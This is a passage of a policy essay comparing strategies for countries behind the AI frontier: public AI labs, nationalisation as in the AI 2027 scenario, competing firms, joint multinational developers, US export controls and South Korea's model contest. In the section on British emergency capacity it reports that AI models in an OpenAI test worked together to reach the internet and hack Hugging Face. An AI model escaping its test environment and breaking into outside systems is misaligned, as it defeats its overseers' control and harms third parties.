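Sitaraman and Pascal expect public employees to cost less because they believe in the mission. Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and used to work in government supercomputing, wrote a hostile reply, *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). He argues that no such affordable AI experts exist, since the leading laboratories pay far more than any government. He adds that an expensive public data centre could stand idle whenever Congress failed to pass a budget.

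Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as proof that the government can innovate quickly. Lockwood thinks it does so when the work has no commercial interest, as with the moon landings. That seems right about recruitment at least. No company was trying to hire bomb designers in 1943, whereas a public AI laboratory has to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

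Sitaraman and Karun Parek have since looked beyond the United States, studying nine countries and identifying four approaches to public AI. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* lists these as outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Sitaraman and Pascal had recommended public options for the United States.

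In one respect, the security argument is stronger for a country behind the frontier, because its suppliers are foreign. When Anthropic announced a cut-off in June 2026, its customers abroad had no court or ministry of their own that could stop it. A state-owned data centre could keep running an open-weight model through such a cut-off. Even if the United States banned further chip exports, the centre's existing chips would still work, so the country would have a few years to find an alternative.

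But owning the building doesn't supply the next generation of chips, which still depends on American export licences. Taking over private data centres helps even less, because it only moves existing chips from their present users, who may include domestic AI developers, to the state's preferred ones. The government would also face a legal fight and have to pay compensation.

A data centre does not come with the researchers who design and train models. The technicians who keep the servers running do a different job, and many of the researchers work for the companies that rent the space.

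### Emergency capacity in Britain

*The case for Nightingale Datacentres* (O'Malley, 2026) is about Britain, which O'Malley calls a middle power. An accident at OpenAI alarmed him. During an internal test, AI models that couldn't reach some of the documents they needed worked together to get onto the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. O'Malley compares the shock to that of the September 11 attacks.

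O'Malley also fears that AI will find flaws in software faster than people can fix them. Cloudflare, which runs important parts of the internet's infrastructure, used Anthropic's Mythos to find more than 2,000 bugs in its own code, 400 of them critical, and Mozilla found 271. Britain's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and warned about its abilities. O'Malley admires the institute but doubts it is enough to protect the country.

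His title alludes to the Nightingale hospitals, which Britain set up within weeks in 2020 to treat Covid patients. The analogy suggests computing capacity for use in a crisis, which could, for example, run thousands of copies of a model that searches the software of banks and power companies for flaws and drafts fixes. This would be a much smaller project than a national laboratory, and a government could build the capacity, rent it or requisition it for a few months.

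The hospitals are an awkward precedent, however, because they treated few patients, partly because there weren't enough nurses. Emergency data centres would need engineers to check and install repairs, and those engineers would already be busy in a crisis.

They would also need a good model. Britain has no frontier developer, so it would have to ask an American company for access or use an open-weight model. The best open-weight model CAISI had assessed was much worse than Mythos at turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The weaker model could still find many flaws, and defenders can search their own code before an attacker sees it. Even so, Britain might get more protection from a guaranteed right to use the best American models in an emergency than from more chips of its own.

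### China's nationalisation in AI 2027

The most detailed account of a lagging country nationalising its AI research is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They based it on forecasts and war games, and consider the part set in 2027 much less certain than what comes before.

In the scenario, China has 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, including smuggled chips, older foreign chips and domestic chips. Its leading developer, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain, a fictional American company. China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research. Chinese companies at first share only ideas, but within months they also share models and divide tasks among their data centres. The best researchers eventually join a collective led by DeepCent.

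Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the collective soon uses almost half of China's compute. In their scenario, much of the rest runs social networks and other services, or sits in small clusters too scattered to be useful. More than 80% of new chips go to a huge, heavily guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power station.

By August 2027 DeepCent can use almost all of China's compute, more than half of which is at Tianwan. But China's share of the world total has fallen to 10%, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent's research advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China's chips are also worse on average and of several types, so they are hard to connect, and the training software is slow and prone to failure. And because AI now does much of the research, the country with the weaker models improves them more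 slowly.

In AI 2027, nationalisation gives DeepCent nearly every chip in China, so further consolidation can add little. China also needs theft to stay close. In February 2027 its spies steal the parameters of OpenBrain's best model, and six months later China is only about two months behind. If both countries consolidate, the one with more chips gains more. The White House is preparing to do so, and could use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centres of its American rivals. That would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, five times China's share.

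In reality, by December 2026 China had not merged its laboratories or sent most of its new chips to one site. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were still rivals, and the state was working on a national network of scattered data centres. These companies were four to nine months behind, much as in the scenario. Anthropic, an American competitor, attributes the small gap to talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation.

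The DeepCent story is fiction and assumes that compute decides the race, so it can't prove that it does. But regardless of the story, nationalisation can gather only the compute already in the country. If a country with 1% of the world's AI compute took every chip from its banks, hospitals and universities, its national laboratory would still have only a tenth of DeepCent's share.

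## The case for keeping several competing firms

A government that can't get many more chips can still try to get better models out of the chips it has. Some writers think several rival developers will manage this better than one champion or a state laboratory. They would still give the state a large role in funding several developers, buying their products and enforcing the rules. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* describes the Chinese government playing similar roles as investor, regulator and buyer, mostly without coercion.

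Khanna wants the state to act as a referee, which would include setting up sandboxes where firms can test new tools. He expects state laboratories to be slower because bureaucracies reward caution, while breakthroughs come from experiments that often fail. He also argues that foreign companies would hesitate to invest in an industry that the government meant to dominate, which matters for Singapore because it depends on foreign investment and on its reputation as a predictable place to do business. But Khanna thinks competition matters most in applications, such as tools for logistics and healthcare, which are the focus of Singapore's AI strategy. His argument therefore doesn't rule out having a single developer for a country's base model.

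The other advocates rely on China's example. David Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. Lin is a former CIA analyst who now advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks ruthless domestic competition has given Chinese AI more momentum than industrial policy has.

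### What competition is supposed to do

Nobody knows in advance which model design or training method will work best. A merged developer, under one management, will probably back one approach, whereas rivals may try several. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the registry in which Chinese developers must file public-facing models before launch. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had concentrated on large general-purpose text models, while most of the other leading developers had spread into video, audio, virtual presenters and products for particular industries. This variety is real, but much of it is in what the firms sell, and making virtual presenters doesn't show anyone how to train a better language model.

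Competition also pushes down prices. In May 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, according to Lin. DeepSeek later made a 75% price cut for V4-Pro permanent. A developer that charges so little has to get as many answers as it can out of each chip, a useful skill in a country short of chips. In June 2026, analysts quoted in *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) expected prices to keep falling because Chinese models were becoming more alike in ability. Chinese competition has affected American prices too, according to *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI decided to cut the price of one GPT-5.6 model by 80% and another by 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned increase.

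But low prices leave developers with less money for chips, and Chinese developers already earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. By August, some leading Chinese developers were reportedly raising their prices to get a better return on their investments (Chen, 2026, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*). A price war is therefore good for a country that mainly wants its hospitals and factories to use AI, but much less clearly good for one that wants to reach the frontier.

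A third benefit is that staff can change jobs. They take unwritten know-how with them, and a researcher whose boss rejects an idea can try it at a rival. In a country with one developer, that researcher has to give up the idea or emigrate. Lin notes that China's whole frontier industry lies within a two-hour flight and that firms offer millions to their rivals' researchers. He sees the poaching as a drawback because firms do it instead of training new people. It would do more harm in a small country, since bidding for the same few researchers raises their pay without adding to their number.

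Rivals can also learn from each other without hiring anyone. Advisor Perspectives' *China’s AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (2025) credits China's open-source releases with letting firms learn quickly from their competitors. This weakens the argument that firms should merge because separate teams repeat each other's work. Teams repeat less of it if they publish their models and explain how they trained them.

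Finally, a government with several suppliers can give each the same task and compare the results and prices. With only one domestic developer, it could still do some of this by using a free Chinese model for comparison. But if the developer did poorly, the government would have no other domestic firm to give the contract to. If it had also barred foreign models from sensitive work, it would have no other supplier for that work.

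### An illustrative model

A simple model shows when splitting a budget is worthwhile. It is only an illustration, and it assumes that a developer's capability depends on compute and luck:

capability = a × ln(compute) + luck

The number a measures how much capability rises with compute. Luck covers everything else that makes one team's model better than another's, such as a good design or an undiscovered bug. It follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

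If the government splits its compute equally between two teams, each has half as much, so each loses a × ln 2, or 0.69a. But the country can use whichever model turns out better. The luckier of two teams is on average 0.56σ above the mean, so splitting gives a better model on average if 0.56σ is more than 0.69a, which happens when σ/a is above 1.23. The table repeats the calculation for three and five teams, with break-even values calculated from unrounded figures.

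| Teams | Loss from splitting compute | Expected gain from the best team's luck | Break-even σ/a | Extra compute equal to one σ of luck at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69a | 0.56σ | 1.23 | 3.4 times |
| 3 | 1.10a | 0.85σ | 1.30 | 3.7 times |
| 5 | 1.61a | 1.16σ | 1.38 | 4.0 times |

Luck must therefore matter a lot for two teams to beat one. A team one standard deviation luckier than average would have to do as well as an average team with 3.4 times the compute.

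The best available evidence on this comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how efficiently each model's developer turned compute into a score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Even among one company's models, after allowing for release dates, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a bell curve, these percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so σ/a would be ln(41)/2.56, or about 1.45.

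That is just above all three break-even values, but the gain is small. Splitting would be equivalent to having 13% more compute with two teams, 14% with three and 8% with five. And 1.45 is probably too high, because some of the spread comes from deliberate choices. A company that trains one model for general use and another for programming will get different scores on a general test even if luck plays no part. Mertens and colleagues also find that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where a champion would have to compete.

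The figure could be higher, because efficiency varies between companies as well as from one model to the next. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. If a government can't tell in advance which of its developers is the efficient one, it has to treat that difference as luck too. DeepSeek's low estimate is also a reason for caution about the data, which exclude models that reason at length before answering, the kind for which DeepSeek became famous in 2025.

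The teams' luck may also be correlated. Developers in one country often read the same papers, buy the same chips and train on the same data, so they may all make the same mistake. If ρ is the correlation between any two teams' luck, the gain from having several teams is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the break-even values rise to 1.74, 1.84 and 1.96, all well above 1.45. Even a correlation of 0.3 eliminates the benefit of having two teams.

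The case for more teams weakens further if a useful model requires a minimum amount of computation. Suppose that minimum is 3 × 10²⁵ operations for the country with 10,000 chips from the arithmetic of one large run. If two teams share the chips, each can perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a useful model. If five teams share them, each can perform only 1.4 × 10²⁵, so none can train one, however lucky they are. The theoretical model also leaves out staff, whom the government would have to split along with the chips.

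The case for competition, fairly weak so far, becomes much stronger if the government splits only part of the budget. Suppose five teams share 20% of the compute for trial runs and the winner gets the other 80%. Giving up a fifth of the compute lowers the winner's final result by only 0.22a. If the trials predicted the final result perfectly, the split would be worthwhile whenever σ/a was above 0.19. If the correlation between a team's luck in the trial and in the final run were only 0.5, the break-even value would be 0.38, still far below 1.45.

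Such a contest works only if the trials are large enough to be informative and the judges choose well. South Korea's judges eliminated the team with the best benchmark results. A merged developer could also run five trials itself. Whether rivals do it better depends on how willing a single management is to fund ideas it doesn't believe in, and to admit afterwards that one of them won. I expect most managements to be bad at this, though I can't show it with the model.

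### How real the competition in China is

Lin counts 5,100 AI firms in China, and Qian finds that private companies have led in both developing and deploying registered models since 2023. Among state-linked companies, China Telecom had filed five models, China Mobile three and the computer maker Inspur seven. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October 2026 that three prominent companies from other parts of the technology industry were developing their own large language models.

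The registry is a rough guide, however, because it lists all of DeepSeek's models as one entry and leaves out military and internal company systems. Some local governments also pay companies to file, so some entries may exist mainly for the subsidy. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025.

Having many firms doesn't guarantee that they will try different approaches. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes developers releasing nearly identical ones. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called the episode a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power. Wang blames how the state allocates money. In 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds. When Beijing names a priority, provinces, private investors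 and founders all rush into it.

The investors are also impatient. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back an investor's shares if the company misses a target, such as a deadline for listing on the stock market. Founders who may have to repay investors with their own money have good reason to copy whatever already works. In the model, their luck is highly correlated, so 130 similar teams may be worth little more than two or three independent ones.

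### How much the state steers

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks planners and free-marketeers both overlook how the Chinese state invests. In The Wire China, she calls it naive to see the state's investment in DeepSeek as simple support for a national champion, and compares it to the way big technology companies invest. Alibaba has reportedly invested in Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), partly through credits for its cloud service, which tie them to Alibaba's data centres.

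China's national AI fund, which started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan, similarly invests in everything from chip design to applications. In Zhang's account, DeepSeek is useful to the rest of this ecosystem because developers around the world use its free models. If those models run well on Huawei's chips, more developers will want Huawei's chips. The state can gain from this even if DeepSeek never makes much profit.

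Yang and Zhang call the wider system a state-orchestrated platform. The government sets standards, organises pilot projects and buys products, while private firms compete for customers. Yang and Zhang measure the system's success by cheap technology and strong supply chains, since the firms may earn very little. Haiqing Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, calls the result "managed pluralism" and cites an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

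DeepSeek's second funding round, in October 2026, fits this account fairly well. The investors included the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT, and state investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that they got no votes in return. But a country can build an ecosystem and back a champion at the same time, and Huawei looks a lot like a champion in chips. Yu describes procurement mandates and informal guidance that steer state-linked data centres away from Nvidia, and Lin says Beijing stops companies from buying American chips they could legally import. China's model developers compete with each other, but they have to give up some compute today to help a domestic chip industry.

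The state also decides what successful firms may do, a role very different from that of the referee Khanna describes. It cancelled the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma criticised regulators. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. It now also wants to limit price competition. In Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026), an official promises cost investigations and price inspections of firms that sell too cheaply.

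Government policy produces some of the competition. Ling Chen, in *China's Economic Involution*, traces China's price wars to growth targets and debt pressures that push local governments to invest in the industries Beijing favours. Chen's cases are property and electric cars, but more than thirty provincial governments are backing rival AI firms in much the same way. China is therefore evidence that a state can spend heavily on an industry without choosing a single winner, and poor evidence for leaving developers alone.

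### Whether a smaller country could copy it

It is hard to know how much of China's progress comes from competition. American developers compete fiercely too, so competition can't explain why one country leads the other. China also has far more compute than a small country, many researchers and, through distillation, some help from American models. Nobody can observe what a merged Chinese developer would have done with the same advantages. The evidence that competition made Chinese AI cheap is much stronger than the evidence that competition made it more capable.

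The advocates partly concede this. Lin thinks the price wars favour quick improvements over the long-term research that produces new methods. Yang and Zhang acknowledge the wasted investment and overcapacity, and accept that the United States may keep its lead in the most advanced models. They think China could still gain more by using cheaper models across its economy.

*The Platform State*, a Sinica podcast interview, names a capable state and a large domestic market as the two conditions for copying the Chinese approach. Vietnam may have a capable state, but it lacks a large domestic market. China could withstand the exit of more than 400 electric-car makers after 2018 because enough strong ones remained, but a country with four AI developers can't lose many.

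Compute presents the same problem. If six developers equally shared China's roughly 10% of the world's AI compute, each would have almost 2%. In a country with 1%, each would have less than 0.2%. Splitting compute reduces capability by the same amount in both countries in the illustrative model, but developers in the country with 1% are far more likely to fall below the minimum scale. That country could still let many firms compete to build applications, and hold small trials among its base-model developers before giving one of them most of the chips.

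## The case for partners abroad instead of a national project

A country that holds trials among its developers still has to train the winner's model on its own chips. The country in the earlier example had 10,000 chips, and a one-gigawatt cluster could do 38 times as much computing in the same time. If ten such countries pooled their chips, the cluster would be only 3.8 times as powerful as the pool. Merging domestic firms can't narrow the gap that much.

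Some writers therefore want mid-sized countries to own a developer jointly. Another proposal is for US allies to join an American-led project. The cheapest option is for a country to train no base model, buy access to foreign models, adapt open-weight ones and spend the savings on getting firms and public services to use them.

### A joint developer

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls countries "bridge powers" if they have good researchers and some chips but can't stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Oxford. They point out that ten countries can split the fixed cost of training a model, and each can then pay to run it for its own users.

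They projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the cluster needed to run it would cost $20.6 billion. Ten members could buy that cluster for about $2 billion each. The projection may be too low, because Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs of $5–10 billion as early as 2026. But even if the cluster cost three times as much, each member would pay about $6 billion.

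Members of a joint project could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they put in. Governments would supervise the project and appoint managers to run it. Most of the chips would be at a few core sites in member countries, and the project would rent as little as possible from foreign companies. The argument for this approach over national champions is that each champion costs its country a great deal, repeats its neighbours' work and still falls behind.

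Even if the G7 countries other than the United States had pooled all the chips in their large clusters in October 2025, they would have had only 7% of the American total and about a third of the Chinese one. According to data that Abecassis and colleagues take from Epoch AI, the six countries' clusters held the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China.

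The plan depends on chips that Europe has yet to install. The EU wants five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. If they all open on time with chips like Nvidia's B200, together they will hold more than the one-gigawatt cluster in the example, but they will be spread across five sites and have other users to serve. Abecassis and colleagues also hope that better methods will make up for fewer chips, citing DeepSeek and Mistral. But they concede that both companies' models were below the frontier, and Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for most of the performance at the frontier.

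Their figures on talent make recruitment look easier than it would be. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count includes a French researcher who has spent ten years at Google in California. The project would have to persuade such people to leave their jobs, and would probably have to match their pay.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more commercial version called the Public AI Company. Its ten possible members include Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. Each government would nominate a company such as Mistral or Cohere, or a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN. These organisations would share chips, train base models together and sell them under one brand. Each would adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data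 centres, much as national airlines fly the planes that Airbus builds.

Governments could buy shares in the company, promise to buy from it, or give it access to their public data and computers. Joint ownership should also make it harder for a foreign buyer to take the results. Tan and colleagues give the example of Silo AI, a Finnish developer that used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it in 2024.

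The proposed first step is a pilot with two laboratories, a team of ten and 100,000 chip-hours of computing, at a cost of about $150,000. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides that much computing in ten hours. The pilot could show whether the laboratories can work together, but probably not whether they can train a frontier model.

### An American project with allied members

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership of governments and companies led by the United States, which already has most of the chips. Its likely other members are the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies, such as France and the Netherlands. The partners would jointly order the next generation of chips, train one model as a pilot and then decide whether to pay for a bigger cluster.

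The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield considers voting and consensus but expects Washington to make the decisions and only consult its partners. He compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme behind the F-35, which countries joined in tiers. Those that paid more got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. If the AI partnership went well, chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it, which would draw in the remaining private laboratories.

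Belfield compares this project with private American laboratories and a purely American state project, but hardly at all with a Korean or French champion. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. An ally has reason to prefer it to a national champion because the model would be at the frontier from the start.

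It is less clear why the United States would agree. Belfield was writing when a frontier training run cost at most $100 million, and he thought that clusters costing hundreds of billions might be too big a risk for most companies. American companies have since found the money themselves, so Washington needs its allies' money less. Some allies have other things to offer. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes the chips. Belfield suggests such countries could threaten to build a joint project of their own, though he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military protection to do it.

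### Buying, adapting and adopting

A country that buys access to AI models does not need to sign a treaty, find partners or train a model. It pays for what it uses, on the supplier's terms. A closed model, whose developer does not release its parameters, runs on the supplier's chips, which may be abroad. An open-weight model can run in any data centre that the country's firms own or rent.

A partner abroad can give customers a frontier model now, while a national champion would need years to produce one that might be months behind. In June 2026, a Korean or French champion needed a better model than China's free, open-weight GLM-5.2 to add to its country's AI capability, though it could add to its country's control over AI without one.

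The money saved could pay for training staff and for rebuilding hospital or factory software around the models. Having the best models doesn't guarantee that anyone will do this work. The ChinaTechNews commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) lists slow adoption by businesses among America's main weaknesses in AI.

Abecassis and colleagues accept that adapting foreign models may be enough for many commercial uses, but they reject it as a national strategy. They note that Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses. They also expect security agencies to stop developers from publishing models once these become dangerous enough, which would leave everyone else with increasingly outdated models. They think the leading countries will use their profits from AI to pull further ahead.

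The licence is the least serious of these problems, because a defence ministry can choose a different model. It would be much more serious if developers stopped publishing their models. They were still publishing in mid-2026, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, but buyers cannot make them continue. If they stopped, a country could keep using the models it had already downloaded, so it would fall behind gradually.

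Tan and colleagues themselves think the world has enough good open models for now and want the Public AI Company to begin by finding customers for them. A country could do this alone and decide later whether to join a bigger project.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans.

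Two weeks later the government let some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 were due to get access, but officials hadn't explained how they chose them (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

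The episode lasted 18 days, or 5% of a year, and the favoured American organisations were ahead of foreign customers for only about four of those days. For most users, that is a weak argument for a national champion. A law firm that has the best model for 95% of the year and an open-weight model for the rest is better off than a firm that always uses a domestic model six months behind.

The calculation is different for a power company that relies on the model to find and fix flaws in its software, because attackers could strike during those 18 days. A government is also most likely to restrict a model when it looks dangerous. Switching to another American supplier might not help. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that a new OpenAI model got only a limited release on the day the government eased the restrictions on Mythos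 5.

A supplier can also refuse customers without a government order. Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offers it only to cyber-defenders it has vetted. A foreign bank with a good reason to want it may still not get it.

South Korea reacted within weeks. In July its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced a Korean model for cybersecurity by the end of the year, according to Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*. Developers would train the country's existing models further on security data, which is much cheaper than building a new base model, and no foreign government could switch the result off. But the existing models are well behind the American ones, and analysts told Park that South Korea still lacked the software, computing capacity and experience of large-scale training needed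 for a frontier model. The plan makes sense as a reserve for emergencies, but the resulting model would be a poor substitute for Mythos in everyday use.

### The November rule on chips

In November 2026 the US government tightened its control over chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, explains in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to stop customers from getting round the limits on chip exports by renting computing in a third country. The bureau uses "super intelligence" here to mean AI.

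The rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

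South Korea, Japan, France, Germany and Canada are not among those five. And because the rule controls chips, it doesn't stop a hospital in Seoul from paying to use an American model. The June order is much stronger evidence that allies could lose access to models.

The rule matters more to countries that want their own data centres. In the five listed countries, companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption from the licence. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian national champion could. The exemption makes it harder for these countries to compete with American companies, whose services become easier to buy.

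The controls may soon expand. ChinaTechNews notes that the rule covers shipping chips but not renting them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote access too. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it was still before the Senate at the start of December. Its supporters have China in mind, but a later administration could use the new power more widely.

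### Delay, shares of the work and vetoes

Joint projects have to be quick, but governments are slow to agree. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year, or almost elevenfold in two years. If ten countries spent two years negotiating a treaty before buying chips, the delay would cancel the tenfold gain from pooling.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the aircraft industry in this respect. New aircraft take many years to develop, whereas AI developers release new models every few months. Airbus also sold to a small number of airlines, many of them under government influence, while AI has hundreds of millions of users whose choices governments can't direct. Companies can move faster than governments, and Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha needed no treaty to merge. Belfield's project would face a delay, because other customers would already have ordered the current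 generation of chips and the partners would have to wait for the next.

Sharing out the work is harder still. France assembled Airbus's planes, Germany made the fuselages, Britain the wings and Spain the tails. Nobody can divide a training run like that. One site gets the big cluster and the best researchers, and the other members get tasks such as testing the model or adapting it to their languages, so every government that pays billions will want to be the host.

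Tan and colleagues want no permanent national quotas, and they would shut the company down if it missed its targets. They warn that politics harmed earlier European projects. Infighting damaged the cloud-computing project Gaia-X, and disputes over money delayed the satellite navigation system Galileo. Both rules are sensible but would be hard to keep once members had laboratories and jobs to protect.

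The members could compromise by spreading the chips across several countries, but training would be slower. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. If that held for large models, ten countries' chips would do only as much work as four to six countries' chips in one place. Training methods have improved since then, so the slowdown may now be smaller.

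The biggest risk for allies in the American-led project is that Washington can overrule them. Belfield replies that they could complain or leave. But an ally that left would leave behind the money it had put into American buildings. He also recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project and had no access to the bomb after the war. The order of June 2026 covered foreigners inside the United States too, so a similar order could shut allied scientists out of a cluster their own governments had helped pay for.

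As a partial remedy, Belfield proposes sending the finished model's parameters to a licensed organisation in each member country. An ally with its own copy would be much safer, but this sharing would also be the hardest concession to win from Washington, which would worry about theft.

A joint developer without the United States would avoid an American veto over its models but not over its chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the computing they have in mind would use American-made processors. Singapore, one of the ten countries that Tan and colleagues name, already needs a licence for these processors under the November rule. The country hosting the main data centre would also have power over the other members, since it could requisition the centre in a crisis. Still, if Washington refused new licences, members could keep using the chips they had already installed,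 whereas allies with only remote access to an American cluster could lose that access immediately.

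## Does concentrating resources close the gap? Programmes since 2025

Shared international developers are still proposals, so the evidence on pooling resources comes from national programmes and company deals. South Korea's programme is the most informative, because the government publicly scored developers and then changed its mind about how to support them. Japan has put most of its money behind one joint venture, Canada's Cohere has merged with Germany's Aleph Alpha, and Chinese state investors have bought into DeepSeek.

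### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched a contest in June 2025 to produce a model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. In January 2026 the judges eliminated two of the five original teams, those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, and Motif later took a vacant place (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). In August the judges eliminated Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

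The eliminations added little to the survivors' computing power. The state provided about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to each of four teams in the first half of 2026 (3,072 in all) and planned to provide about 1,000 to each of three teams in the second half (3,000 in all). It was dividing roughly the same number of chips among fewer teams, so each survivor would get about 30% more. The world's AI capacity grows by that much in less than three months. The contest is a very weak test of consolidation because even its winners never had many chips.

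The August scores explain how the team with the best benchmark results could lose.

| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Benchmarks carried the most points, but the teams' benchmark scores were close together. Motif led the weakest team on benchmarks by at most four points, but it came last with users, five points behind the team they scored highest. Users therefore had more influence on the result than their 25% weight suggests. mt.co.kr's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reports only 49 professional users of AI, who controlled 15 points, and 184 members of the public, who controlled the other ten.

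The contest used a single score for two goals, adoption and capability. The ministry praised the survivors for things that matter to customers. Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and worked with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. SK Telecom already had large commercial customers, and LG's model did well on reliability and risk management. These are good reasons to expect Koreans to use the models, but they are little evidence of whether a team can catch up with OpenAI.

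None of the teams came near the 95% target. The three leading American models scored between 61 and 63 on the Artificial Analysis index, so Motif's 47 was 75% of the top score. It needed about 60 to reach 95% (mt.co.kr gives 57, which is too low if the leader is at 63). Ryu, the vice minister in charge, said at a briefing that the gap had narrowed since the first stage, and that there was growing agreement that the competitive format should be replaced by a push for a frontier-level model.

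Still, 47 was a good result for the money, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) puts the cost of the whole contest up to September at about 200 billion won, or $150 million. One leading American training run can cost several times as much.

Motif's success counts against an early merger, because Motif was not one of the five teams chosen in August 2025. Merging those five into a champion at the start would have excluded the developer of the country's best model, probably leaving it without state chips. The teams' results also varied a lot. All four scored above 31, so the weakest may have been as much as 16 points behind Motif, which was itself 16 points behind the American leader. The state had given the four teams about the same number of chips, though the larger companies also had their own resources.

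### The frontier project

The South Korean government started to doubt the contest in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Mythos. It consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and Ryu says they agreed that AI competition had moved to a different level. He describes the contest as aiming at a "moving target" from the beginning (이, 2026, *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*). He denies that it failed and says the government will still choose two finalists around mid-February 2027.

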